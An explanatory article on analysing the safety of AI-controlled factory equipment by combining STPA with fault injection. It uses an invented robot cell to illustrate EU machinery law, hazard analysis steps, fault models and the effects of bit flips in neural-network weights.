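# Combining STPA with fault injection for safety analysis of AI-controlled production systems

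## AI in control of production equipment, and why its safety is hard to analyse

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for identifying how the control of a machine or plant could become unsafe before an accident occurs. In fault injection, engineers deliberately corrupt a running system, or a simulation of it, and record what follows. They can use the STPA results to choose which faults to inject, then test whether the predicted dangers occur. This combination is attractive for factories that use neural networks to make control decisions, because nobody can tell from a network's weights what it will do in a new situation. However, the best-known experiments concern a surgical robot and a driving agent, and how far their results apply to factories is a separate question.

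An AI-controlled production system is a manufacturing system in which software trained on data chooses or shapes the commands to physical equipment. The more common term in the engineering literature is a cyber-physical production system (CPPS) with AI components, where "cyber-physical" means that networked computers and the physical processes around them interact closely. A learning-enabled component is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules.

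### Where the learned components sit

Some learned components work close to the sensors, such as a perception network that turns camera images into the positions of workpieces and people. A motion planner then turns those positions into a path and a speed. In process control, a trained model might set an oven temperature or the feed rate of a cutting tool. Scheduling software is furthest from the motors because it only decides which machine gets which job and when, but a schedule that sends a vehicle down an aisle during maintenance can still endanger someone.

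*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025), a presentation from the science division of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, examines a small self-driving flatbed that carries raw material and finished parts between machines. A "black-box" AI makes every steering and speed decision using cameras and laser range-finders. The vehicle has no guide wires or magnetic tape to follow, and people and pallets keep moving around the shop floor.

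It is less clear how much of this AI already performs safety-critical tasks. In their literature review *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems*, Morozov, Fabarisov and colleagues describe AI in production as mainly an assisting technology for tasks that are not safety-critical, with a clear trend towards safety-critical ones.

The running example is an invented robot cell in which a robot arm moves workpieces from a conveyor to a machine tool. A learned motion planner sets the arm's velocity using images from a camera in the cell. A separate safety controller, which follows written rules and has its own distance sensor, can stop the arm but cannot steer it. A worker sometimes enters the cell, for instance to clear a jam.

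### Faults, hazards and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect or disturbance, an error is the wrong internal state it causes, and a failure is the wrong external behaviour that can follow. In the robot cell, a loose camera mount is a fault, and it may have no effect for months. Once the camera tilts, the planner's estimate of the worker's position is off by half a metre, which is an error. If the planner then commands a speed that its specification forbids at the true distance, that is a failure. This sequence can stop at any stage. Morozov and colleagues include runs in which the system detects the error and recovers, and others in which it finishes its task with the error still present.

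A loss is an outcome the analysis is meant to prevent, such as an injury or a damaged machine. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss in unfavourable surroundings. In the robot cell, the main hazard is that the arm moves too fast to stop before it reaches the worker. Failures and hazards overlap only in part. An arm that freezes in mid-air has failed, but it usually endangers no one. A hazard can also arise without a failure, if the arm moves exactly as specified but the specification does not account for where the worker stands.

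For risk, Morozov and colleagues adopt a definition by Kaplan and Garrick, which answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Formally, risk is a set of triplets,

$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\},$$

where $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ its likelihood and $x_i$ a measure of the damage. It is tempting to multiply $p_i$ by $x_i$ and report one number. But a bruise worth 1 unit of damage that happens once in ten years and a death worth 1,000 units that happens once in ten thousand years both come to 0.1 units a year, and few factories would treat them alike. The set is also never complete, since no analyst can list every failure scenario. The practical aim is to find the most damaging and the most probable ones.

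### What European law asks of the manufacturer

The international standard ISO 12100 turns these ideas into a procedure for machinery. The manufacturer first defines the limits of the machine: its intended use and foreseeable misuse, its lifespan and maintenance intervals, the space it shares with people, and its environment. The manufacturer then identifies hazards, estimates each risk from severity and probability, and judges whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the manufacturer reduces the risk and repeats the procedure.

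The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, makes much the same loop a legal duty from 20 January 2027. It replaces Directive 2006/42/EC on that date, with no overlap, according to *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* by TÜV NORD, a German certification body. Two of its requirements bear directly on learned control. The risk assessment must cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" develops in the way its maker intended, and risks from the interaction of machines that work together as one.

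The Regulation's requirements for control systems are more concrete. Neither a fault in the control system's hardware or logic nor a reasonably foreseeable human error may lead to a hazardous situation. A self-evolving control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The clause on faults could almost serve as the pass criterion for a fault-injection test, though it specifies no test. Article 3, which holds the main definitions, does not define "self-evolving", so it is open to argument whether the term covers a network that its maker trains once and then freezes.

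Some products need an outside assessor. The European Parliament's summary of the Regulation lists six higher-risk categories, including safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. Industry associations asked to postpone the outside assessment of AI systems until at least 24 months after the Commission had settled the topic in its official guide. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the request, and the 2026 amendment described below does not include this delay.

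Under the European Union's definition, a safety component can be software, but it must serve a safety function, be placed on the market independently, and be something the machine could run without or replace with a normal component. A learned person-detector sold as an add-on to stop the arm would qualify. The learned planner in the robot cell probably would not, because the arm cannot work without it, even though no other part is more capable of causing the hazard. The manufacturer's general risk assessment must still cover the planner.

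The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, used to apply more directly to machinery. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of certain products, or is itself such a product, and the product requires third-party assessment. Machinery was in Section A of the Act's Annex I, which lists the product laws to which the full high-risk duties apply. That changed on 27 July 2026, when an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744) came into force. Its adopted text moves machinery to Section B, where only the few provisions named in Article 2(2) of the Act apply (Council of the European Union, 2026). In exchange, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which are to apply by 2 August 2028.

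In practice, a manufacturer should not need a second conformity assessment under the AI Act, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks. Until machinery standards for AI exist, the manufacturer may use the AI Act's standards to show conformity. The Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements apply in full from January.

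Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues that moving machinery to Section B leaves a two-year gap in which no binding rules on data governance or bias cover systems such as an AI-triggered emergency brake on a forklift. This criticism is fair but incomplete. The clauses on self-evolving control still bind manufacturers in the meantime, and the move is only part of the cause of the gap. Under the same omnibus, the high-risk duties for products that stayed in Section A start on 2 August 2028, so machinery falls behind those products only if the delegated acts come late.

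### Why methods built on failing parts struggle

The law requires the manufacturer to identify hazards, but its list of steps does not specify a technique. Two techniques are common in industry. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst considers how each part of a system could fail and traces the effects. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from an unwanted event, such as a collision, works back through AND and OR gates to basic events, typically failures of parts, and can then combine their probabilities.

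Now suppose that nothing in the robot cell fails. An arm moving at speed $v$, with reaction time $t$ and braking deceleration $a$, needs a stopping distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With an invented reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the arm needs 0.2 metres to stop from 1 m/s and 0.6 metres from 2 m/s. The engineers have never seen the planner exceed 1 m/s, so they set the safety controller to stop the arm when a person comes within 0.4 metres, twice the distance needed at that speed. Later they retrain the planner for shorter cycle times, and it begins to use 2 m/s on one stretch, well within the arm's rated speed. When the worker steps in, the safety controller reacts at 0.4 metres, but the arm can't stop in time and hits the worker. The camera, planner, arm and safety controller all met their specifications. A careful analyst might have caught this, but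 no row in an FMEA worksheet prompts the question, because the danger comes from the interaction between the planner and the safety controller, whose stopping threshold the engineers had based on an assumption about the planner's speed.

A perception network can work as built and still behave unsafely, for example by overlooking a crouching worker. This is called a functional insufficiency. An analyst can enter it in a worksheet as a failure mode, as Chambers does for the factory vehicle. The entry for a vision system that misreads its surroundings in unfamiliar light scores 9 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 7 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to a priority number of 315. The occurrence score is the weak one. A bearing's failure history could justify such a score, but how often unfamiliar light occurs depends on the building and on what the training images contain.

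AI can also undermine risk calculations that assume safeguards fail independently. In one of Chambers's worksheets, a navigation error occurs with a frequency of 0.1 a year, and four protective layers, with failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1, are meant to prevent a collision. Multiplying these figures gives one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target. However, the first layer is the vehicle's own anomaly detector, which, according to the worksheet, may fail together with the main AI if both learned from similar data. Without that layer, the collision frequency only just meets the target. If the second layer, a remote operator, also reacts too late, the frequency is ten times the target.

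Specialists disagree about how serious these difficulties are. BAuA, Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, has stated that FMEA and fault trees can no longer adequately describe the safety of such systems, but this is a premise from a research project's outline, not a result. Morozov and colleagues, some of whom work at the same institute, call the reliability analysis of AI an entirely open question. Chambers is more hopeful and argues that engineers can adapt the traditional methods to simple AI systems by adding prompts such as "overconfidence" and "drift". The argument rests on conceptual worksheets that leave out hardware faults. The new prompts do help an analyst think of errors a network might make, but they help less with the retrained planner above, which made no errors by its own specification.

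### What STPA and fault injection each add

STPA treats accidents as failures of control, not only of parts. The analyst draws the controllers, their commands and their feedback, then identifies the contexts in which giving or withholding a command would lead to a hazard. The next step is to look for causes. In the robot cell, a command for high speed while the worker is close is unsafe whether the camera broke or the network produced a wrong output from a perfect image. The analysis also identifies the 0.4-metre setting as an assumption about the arm built into the safety controller.

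Fault injection tests the system itself or a simulation of it. Engineers might freeze the camera image for half a second, shift a worker's reported position, or delay the stop command, then measure how close the robot arm comes to the worker. They do not need to explain how the network produces its outputs, because the network runs as part of the experiment.

Fault injection allows too many possible experiments to run them all. With 20 signals, 5 types of fault, 10 sizes, 5 durations and 600 possible starting moments in a one-minute work cycle, there are three million single-fault runs, which would take nearly six years to simulate at one minute each. Most of them would disturb an arm with nobody near it. An STPA result can narrow the experiments to, for example, stale images at the moment when the worker enters and the arm is moving towards the door. The injection then shows whether the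 hazard follows or the safety controller prevents it, which engineers could only suppose from the analysis on paper. In terms of the risk triplet, STPA and fault injection together can supply scenarios and show which of them end in a hazard. The likelihood $p_i$ has to come from elsewhere, because the engineers decide how often each fault occurs in the tests.

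## How STPA analyses a learned controller

STPA builds on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson set out in *Engineering a Safer World*. In STAMP, an accident happens because the people and machines in control do not keep the system within safe limits. Older methods treat an accident as the end of a chain of failures, so the remedy is to prevent one of the failures or put a barrier behind it.

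The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to illustrate an accident in which no component failed. Sensors on the lander's legs were supposed to report touchdown so that the software could shut down the descent engines. The sensors also gave false signals as the legs unfolded, which was normal behaviour, but the software requirements did not mention it. Because the software had started running early to even out the load on the processor, it treated the false signals as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

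*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) divides a spacecraft's controller into a process model, which is the controller's estimate of the spacecraft's state, and a control algorithm, which chooses commands based on that estimate. In one lander accident, the algorithm's rule of switching off the engines after touchdown was reasonable, but the process model wrongly indicated that the spacecraft had landed while it was still in the air. An analyst cannot locate either part in a neural network.

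### The four steps on the robot cell

The first step is to define what the analysis should prevent. For the robot cell, the losses are an injury to a person (L1) and damage to the arm, the machine tool or a workpiece (L2). Two hazards can lead to these losses: the arm moves too fast to stop before it reaches a person (H1), or the arm is in the path of the machine tool's moving parts (H2). Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to list no more than about seven to ten hazards and not to refer to components in them. "Camera failure" would be a poor entry because it draws attention to broken cameras and away from cases where the camera works but the planner misreads its images.

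In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure. The arm is at the bottom. The planner, which sends velocities, and the safety controller, which can send a stop, are side by side above it. The camera feeds the planner, and the distance sensor feeds the safety controller. The engineers are at the top because they retrain the planner and set the stopping threshold. Downward arrows are commands and upward arrows are feedback. An arrow shows that a command or signal can pass, but the receiver may not act on it.

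This drawing already shows the weakness in the 0.4-metre threshold. No arrow connects the planner with the safety controller, and the distance sensor does not measure the arm's speed. Leveson and Thomas warn that two controllers arranged like this may depend on assumptions about each other's actions.

In the third step, the analyst examines how each command could lead to a hazard. STPA has four standard types of unsafe control action, and the robot cell has at least one of each.

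| Type | Unsafe control action in the robot cell | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The planner does not command a lower speed when a person enters while the arm is moving towards the door | H1 |
| Provided when unsafe | The planner commands 2 m/s towards a person who is half a metre away | H1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The safety controller commands a stop only after the person is closer than the arm's stopping distance | H1 |
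| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The safety controller releases the stop while the person is still within the arm's reach | H1 |

The analysis also covers commands that look harmless. A stop, for example, is unsafe if it leaves the arm in the path of the machine tool's closing door (H2). Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but this applies only to the ways a command can be unsafe, and the analyst must still think of the contexts. Each context must describe the true state of the cell, such as "a person is half a metre away". The controller's estimate of that state belongs in the fourth step. The analyst keeps an unsafe control action on the list even when a safeguard exists, because STPA assumes the worst case, in which the safeguard does not work.

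Each unsafe control action, turned round, becomes a constraint on its controller. To avoid the late stop in the table, the safety controller must act while the gap $D$ between arm and person is still large enough. The stopping distance is only part of that gap, because the person may be moving as well. If the person walks towards the arm at speed $w$, they keep approaching for the whole stopping time $t + v/a$. The safety controller must therefore command the stop while

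$$D \geq vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + w\left(t + \frac{v}{a}\right).$$

With the earlier figures of 0.1 seconds and 5 m/s², and a walking speed of 1 m/s, the arm needs a gap of 1.1 metres at 2 m/s and 0.5 metres at 1 m/s. The engineers' threshold of 0.4 metres was therefore too small for someone walking in even before they retrained the planner, though it was enough then for someone standing still.

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for causes. Some loss scenarios explain why a controller would give an unsafe command or withhold a necessary one. Others explain how a correct command could fail to take effect. New practitioners often get stuck here, and Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for scenarios that also helps reviewers find gaps. For the robot cell, the list would include at least these four:

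- The camera link freezes for half a second as the worker enters. The planner is still using an image of an empty cell and commands 2 m/s, so the arm travels a metre before the next image arrives.
- The worker crouches to clear a jam. The camera image is sharp, but the training images showed mostly standing people, and the planner does not slow the arm.
- Engineers retrain the planner, which begins to use 2 m/s, but leave the stopping threshold at 0.4 metres, as in the earlier example.
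- The safety controller commands a stop in time, but worn brakes have halved the deceleration. From 2 m/s, the arm now needs 1 metre to stop instead of 0.6.

The worn brakes cause the hazard without any unsafe control action, because the command was correct. Engineers could reproduce the frozen image and the worn brakes almost directly as injected faults. The crouching and retraining scenarios need a different kind of test because nothing in them is broken.

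### What changes when the controller is a neural network

An engineer can answer the fourth step's questions about the safety controller by reading its code. The controller's process model is one number, the distance to the nearest person, and its control algorithm is one rule, which stops the arm when that distance falls below 0.4 metres. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might issue an unsafe command: it fails physically, its algorithm is inadequate, it receives an unsafe command from another controller, or its process model is wrong. Because the rules are written down, the engineer can check each of these in turn.

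The planner has no such rules for analysts to read, only a large set of weights. These weights may encode something like an estimate of where people are, or only pixel patterns that coincided with low speeds during training. The *Handbook* tells analysts to look for flaws in the specified algorithm or its implementation, but nobody specified how the planner should turn an image into a speed, because training produced that mapping.

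The first three steps of STPA still work because they deal with commands and the true state of the cell. In the fourth step, the analyst has to guess what will make the network fail. Crouching is on the list because people expect a crouching worker to be hard to detect. The network may cope well with crouching but miss a standing worker whose jacket matches the conveyor, and an analyst could not learn this from the control structure. STPA can specify which outputs are unsafe in each context, but it cannot identify the images that produce them, so any loss scenario that depends on the network's response is a hypothesis until someone tests it on the network.

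### Extending the analysis to training and development

If the finished network is opaque, an analyst can still examine how people developed it. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Only two modelled development as well as operation, and none modelled anything smaller than a whole component. Qi and colleagues therefore proposed DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for the development process and for the layers inside the network. The development loops cover data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, with the developers as controllers and their design choices as control actions.

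Qi and colleagues' main case study is an automatic emergency brake for a car, controlled by a deep Q-network. Such a network learns from rewards in simulation, estimates the future reward of each available action and selects the action with the highest estimate. The unsafe control actions they identified include an incomplete reward function, in which the developer forgets a secondary goal, and wrong training settings. They traced how both could lead to injuries and damaged vehicles.

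In theory, this part of DeepSTPA transfers well to the robot cell. Engineers might reward the planner for short cycle times and forget to penalise speeds at which the safety controller can no longer stop the arm. Ordinary STPA can also find this problem if the analyst includes the engineers in the control structure, as in the robot cell above, but DeepSTPA includes them routinely.

The layer-level analysis is less convincing. One entry describes a convolutional layer, which extracts features from an image, using too large a window or step and so passing on too little information. This is a possible cause, but the entry does not name a driving situation in which a command would be unsafe, which the *Handbook* requires. The proposed remedies, such as more varied training data and a reshaped reward, are common practice in machine learning. The evidence for DeepSTPA as a whole is also thin. Qi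 and colleagues' comparison rates ordinary STPA as identifying hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA as doing so "comprehensively" but taking more time. They give no counts, and they did not test whether any of the added unsafe control actions leads to a collision.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, kept closer to the original method and applied it to three systems: a linear regression model that warns of sepsis in premature infants, a reinforcement-learning system that doses insulin for people with diabetes, and a group of image generators that artists use for storyboards. None of them works in production. From these cases they developed a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

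Rismani and colleagues found that the third step needed very little change, but the others needed more. They widened the list of losses to include privacy and creativity, and drew the system boundaries around development and use because developers control the data and the design but not what a model learns. They also found that a component can change its place in the control structure. If a hospital requires physicians to act on the sepsis warning, the warning system in effect controls the physicians, although its official role is to advise them. The same would be true in a factory if operators had to follow the scheduling software.

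The most useful addition for production is a class of loss scenarios in which a system's capabilities change after its safeguards were designed, for example through retraining or wider use. The retrained planner in the robot cell is one such case. Rismani and colleagues also repeatedly found missing feedback between the people who collect a dataset and those who later train a model on it. In the robot cell, the engineers who train the planner might never learn that the cameras recorded only day shifts.

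The lead author carried out all three analyses, then checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. The case studies show that an analyst can apply STPA to quite different kinds of AI, but they do not measure how many hazards the method missed. Neither extension solves the problem of the fourth step. If engineers learn that few training images show crouching workers, they have good reason to test for crouching, but they still do not know how the network will respond.

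### STPA studies of robots and industrial processes

Most of this research concerns vehicles. In the survey by Qi and colleagues, eleven of the 31 papers deal with autonomous cars, and six with either teams of mobile robots or collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. Nearly all the papers stop at safety requirements. Only four go on to derive test cases, and one of those four concerns collaborative and mobile robots.

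In *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot*, Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues (2023) applied STPA to two common factory machines, a cooperative robot and an autonomous mobile robot. They chose STPA because existing safety approaches handle the complexity of autonomous industrial systems poorly. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies STPA outside factories, to a robot that works close to people while assisting with breast imaging.

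*Hazard Analysis with STPA Methods* examines continuous casting, in which molten metal flows into a mould and a controller has to keep its level steady. Overflow or underfill endangers workers and spoils the product. The paper claims to be the first to apply STPA to level control in "free stream" casting. It identifies delayed actuator responses, inaccurate sensor feedback and unintended effects of feedback loops as causes that traditional methods might miss. This is plausible for the feedback loops, but a competent FMEA would probably include a slow actuator and an inaccurate sensor, because both are failures of single parts.

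### Automating the search for unsafe control actions

The third step is laborious because the number of contexts grows quickly with each added variable. If the analyst describes the robot cell by the person's distance (in three bands), the arm's direction (towards the person or away) and the gripper (full or empty), each command has 12 contexts. Six variables with three values each would give 729, and the analyst would have to consider every type of unsafe control action in each.

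Researchers have been formalising this step for years. In the framework *FSTPA-I*, the engineer specifies the state variables, their possible values and the timing properties of the commands, so that software can do part of the work. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) provides rules that turn each critical combination of variables into a precise unsafe control action and then into a software safety requirement. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) uses a separate context table for each command, with separate entries for when the command comes too late or stops too soon.

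Carnegie Mellon University's *Formalization and Automation of STPA with Robustness (FASR)* (2025) describes a more recent tool, FASR, for which engineers model the critical parts of a system in SysML, a modelling language for systems engineering. The tool translates this model into the formal language TLA+ and analyses the system's robustness, meaning how far behaviour can deviate before the system violates its requirements. It then classifies the harmful deviations in the controller's actions and reports them as unsafe control actions.

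*FASR* (2026), the paper on the tool, describes its identification of unsafe control actions as automated and complete. It can only be complete relative to the model, so if the engineers leave out the worker's walking speed, the tool cannot find the unsafe control actions that depend on that speed. The paper demonstrates FASR on an aircraft brake controller, the same type of system as Leveson and Thomas's teaching example. In a study with nine participants, most considered the tool a useful aid and suggested improvements. This is encouraging, but their opinions do not show how many unsafe control actions the tool finds or misses compared with a human analyst.

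For the robot cell, an engineer could describe the safety controller to such a tool in a few lines. The planner is harder to describe, because nobody can write out a neural network's behaviour in SysML. The engineer could instead model the speeds the planner is allowed to command and let the tool search for dangerous deviations from them. That would save time but would again cover only the planner's outputs, not the images that lead to them.

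Large language models may also help with the analysis. According to the survey by Qi and colleagues, a 2023 study of autonomous vehicles, also led by Qi, was the first to investigate how STPA could use ChatGPT. A language model might suggest contexts that an engineer's list of variables leaves out, which a formal tool cannot do. But it does not guarantee completeness, so an analyst has to check its suggestions against the hazards and look for gaps.

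### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Leveson and Thomas write that in all the comparisons they refer to, STPA found every causal scenario that the traditional methods found and many more, often involving software or no failure at all. They add that STPA took much less time and money.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, put the method to a test with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. They divided the students at random into three groups of seven. Each group used fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA once, each time on a different system: a train door controller, an anti-lock brake or an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The groups had two hours of training and two hours of working time for each task, and the experiment produced nine lists of software safety requirements. The averages were:

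| | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Working time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The differences in effectiveness were statistically significant, and so was the extra time STPA took. The extra time contradicts the claim that STPA costs less, at least for beginners, although STPA's output per minute was still slightly higher than FMEA's. The STPA groups used almost all of the two hours, so they might have found more without the limit.

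The shares in the first row of the table are fractions of all the requirements that the three methods produced, because nobody had a list of the true hazards. The unrounded shares add up to exactly 1, so either no two methods found the same requirement or the count included duplicates. In both cases, the figures are hard to read as shares of real dangers found. A method that splits one requirement into three would score higher without making anything safer. Coverage of requirement types is less sensitive to such splitting, and on that measure STPA's lead over FMEA shrinks to seven percentage points.

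The experiment also does not confirm that STPA finds everything the older methods do. STPA found only 70 per cent of the requirement types that the three methods found between them. The participants were students with little experience of safety analysis, so the experiment does not fairly test the method at its best, but it does show what a company might get from its first attempt.

Other comparisons depend more on the judgement of the people making them. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner summarise a 2014 study in which Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the standard safety assessment process for civil aircraft, using a wheel brake as an example. STPA identified hazards that the standard process omitted, especially in software, human factors and operations. This supports the general claim, but the developers of STPA made the comparison.

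The evidence so far suggests that STPA leads analysts to write more requirements, and more varied ones, than fault trees or FMEA. Comparing the lists of requirements cannot show whether the additional ones address hazards that would occur in practice.

### The case against probabilities

STPA does not assign probabilities to its scenarios, and its developers consider this a strength. Leveson and Thomas argue that a probability makes sense only for random events. Wear in a bearing is random, but software, people and design errors are not. In the robot cell, the 0.4-metre threshold is too small every time a worker walks into the path of the arm while it is moving at full speed, so the threshold has no random failure rate.

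Their second objection is that the calculations usually assume independent failures. They cite an airliner battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A battery malfunction also shut down power to the system that was supposed to remove the smoke, so the two failures were not independent. According to the slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, both battery fires occurred within the Boeing 787's first 50,000 flight hours. At the manufacturer's rate, the expected number in that time was 0.005, so the actual number was 400 times higher.

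The slides also raise the practical objection that no test programme could confirm a requirement such as fewer than five cases of unintended braking during take-off in a billion flights. Engineers would learn that the figure was wrong only after a loss. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) extends the criticism to the process industries, arguing that their standard tools, including probabilistic risk assessment, depend on assumptions about accident causes that are no longer complete.

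These are good reasons to distrust invented numbers, but without numbers the analyst has a long list and little guidance on where to start. Leveson and Thomas recommend ranking the results by the losses they lead to. This hardly helps in the robot cell, because every entry in the table leads to an injury. Some STPA users have therefore started using numbers again. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), which uses electric vertical-takeoff aircraft as its case study, cites earlier work that assigned FMEA-style risk priority numbers to unsafe control actions or combined STPA with Bayesian networks, which calculate how probabilities depend on one another.

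Engineers can measure how often a learned component makes some kinds of error. For example, they can count how often a network overlooks a person in 10,000 test images, but the resulting error rate applies only to images of that kind.

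## How faults are injected into learned control systems

An error rate measured on test images leaves out everything that happens after the network produces its output. In the robot cell, a wrong estimate of the worker's position affects safety only by changing the speed the planner commands, and the next camera image or the safety controller may still prevent harm. Fault injection includes these effects because engineers disturb one part of the control loop while the whole loop keeps running.

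### The parts of an injection experiment

The method comes from research on fault-tolerant computers. Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault Injection for Dependability Validation*, proposed injecting physical faults into a prototype to check the mechanisms that should detect errors and keep the system working. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, describe a series of such experiments by four sets, whose initials spell FARM:

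- **Faults (F)** are the disturbances to inject, such as a camera image that freezes for half a second.
- **Activation (A)** is the workload during the experiment. In the robot cell, this might be a worker walking in while the arm moves towards the door.
- **Readouts (R)** are the recorded data, such as the arm's speed, the distance to the worker and the time of any stop command.
- **Measures (M)** are the results that engineers calculate from the readouts, such as the share of runs in which the arm stops in time.

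The effect of an injected fault depends on the workload, which is easy to neglect. A frozen image of an empty cell does no harm while the cell stays empty, because the old and new images are the same. Arlat and colleagues would say that this fault stays dormant and never becomes an error. They treat such a run as not significant if the aim is to test how well the system handles errors.

The standard measure is coverage, the share of runs in which the system reacts as it should within the observation time $T$:

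$$\hat{C}(T) = \frac{N(T)}{n},$$

where $N(T)$ is the number of runs with the right reaction and $n$ is the number of runs counted. Suppose engineers freeze the image 1,000 times. In 400 of these runs the freeze causes an error, and in 380 of those the safety controller stops the arm in time. Coverage is then 380 out of 400, or 95 per cent. If the engineers also count the 600 dormant faults as successes, it rises to 98 per cent, and they could bring it close to 100 per cent by adding more runs with an empty cell.

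Moradi and Denil's *Machine-learning assisted model-implemented fault injection* uses "coverage" in almost the opposite sense, defining fault coverage as the share of injected faults that turn out to be catastrophic. A high value means that the engineers chose their faults well, whereas for Arlat and colleagues it means that the machine handled the faults. Hazard coverage is a third quantity, the share of hazards on a stated list that a campaign has produced.

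These figures are all conditional on a fault having occurred, so Arlat and colleagues combine coverage with separate estimates of how often each fault arises. They recommend drawing both the faults and the workloads at random from those expected in operation. Random sampling of this kind works well for estimating reliability but is a slow way to look for rare dangers.

### Fault models along the control loop

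Morozov and colleagues list the kinds of fault that can affect a production system, including sensor noise, lost network packets, flipped bits and mechanical failures. The table shows the main ones by their place in the robot cell's control loop. Here $y(t)$ is the correct reading at time $t$, and the fault begins at time $t_0$.

| Site | Fault model | Example in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Noise: $y(t) + \varepsilon(t)$, with a random error $\varepsilon$ | The worker's measured position jumps by a few centimetres |
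| | Drift: $y(t) + r(t - t_0)$, with a constant rate $r$ | The measured distance grows by an extra centimetre each day |
| | Freeze: $y(t_0)$ | The camera keeps sending the same image |
| | Dropout: no reading | The camera sends nothing |
| Messages | Delay: $y(t - \tau)$, or loss | The stop command arrives 0.1 seconds late, or never |
| Computer | Flipped bits in weights, activations or other memory | One of the planner's weights changes sign |
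| Planner output | Replacement by a wrong value | The commanded speed is always 2 m/s |
| Actuators | Weak, slow or stuck response | The brakes deliver half the usual deceleration |

A fault's duration can matter as much as its size. After 20 days, the drifting distance sensor reports the worker 0.2 metres too far away, so the safety controller starts stopping the arm at a true distance of 0.2 metres instead of 0.4. The arm needs all of that distance to stop from 1 m/s, which leaves no margin. Engineers can test this without simulating the 20 days by injecting the final offset at the start of a run.

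A freeze can be more dangerous than a dropout because software can easily detect a missing image, but a repeated image looks valid unless something checks its timestamp. The effect of lost commands depends on whether the arm stops or continues at its last speed.

A bit flip in a network's weights can affect every command until someone reloads the network, whereas one in an activation, an intermediate value computed for each input, affects a single calculation.

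Engineers can also corrupt the planner's output directly instead of injecting faults into the computer that runs it. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) did this with two driving systems, from NVIDIA and Baidu, by setting the outputs of software modules to their minimum or maximum. An injected speed of 2 m/s can represent either a hardware fault or a working network's failure to detect a crouching worker. This method shows the consequences of a wrong output, but not whether the network would ever produce it.

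Morozov and colleagues also want engineers to consider combinations of faults. For the robot cell, testing every pair of faults from the three million single-fault runs estimated earlier would take about 4.5 trillion runs.

### What one flipped bit does

Radiation, electrical disturbance or a low supply voltage can turn a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The effect depends on which bit changes. A 32-bit floating-point number normally has the value

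$$(-1)^s \times 2^{e-127} \times (1 + f),$$

with one bit for the sign $s$, eight for the exponent $e$ and 23 for the fraction $f$. A weight of 0.5 has $s = 0$, $e = 126$ and $f = 0$. In binary, its exponent is 01111110.

| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Highest exponent bit | $2^{127}$, about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | $2^{-65}$, about $2.7 \times 10^{-20}$ |
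| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5 plus about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ |

Only one of the 32 possible bit flips produces an enormous number. The other 31 change the weight by at most 1, and changes of that size often have little effect on the network's output. Each unit adds up many products, so an error in one of them may hardly affect the sum. Many networks also set negative values to zero, which removes any error that only made a negative value more negative. At the output, an error has no effect if it favours the option that already scored highest.

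The enormous value, by contrast, swamps every other term in the sum and carries on into later layers. A range check is a simple defence. Engineers record the range of values that occur in normal operation, then limit anything outside it or replace it with zero. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit that sets out-of-range results to zero and adds only about 0.1 per cent to the chip's area and power consumption. The circuit does not recover the correct value, and it cannot detect errors within the normal range, such as those that might follow when a weight changes from 0.5 to −0.5.

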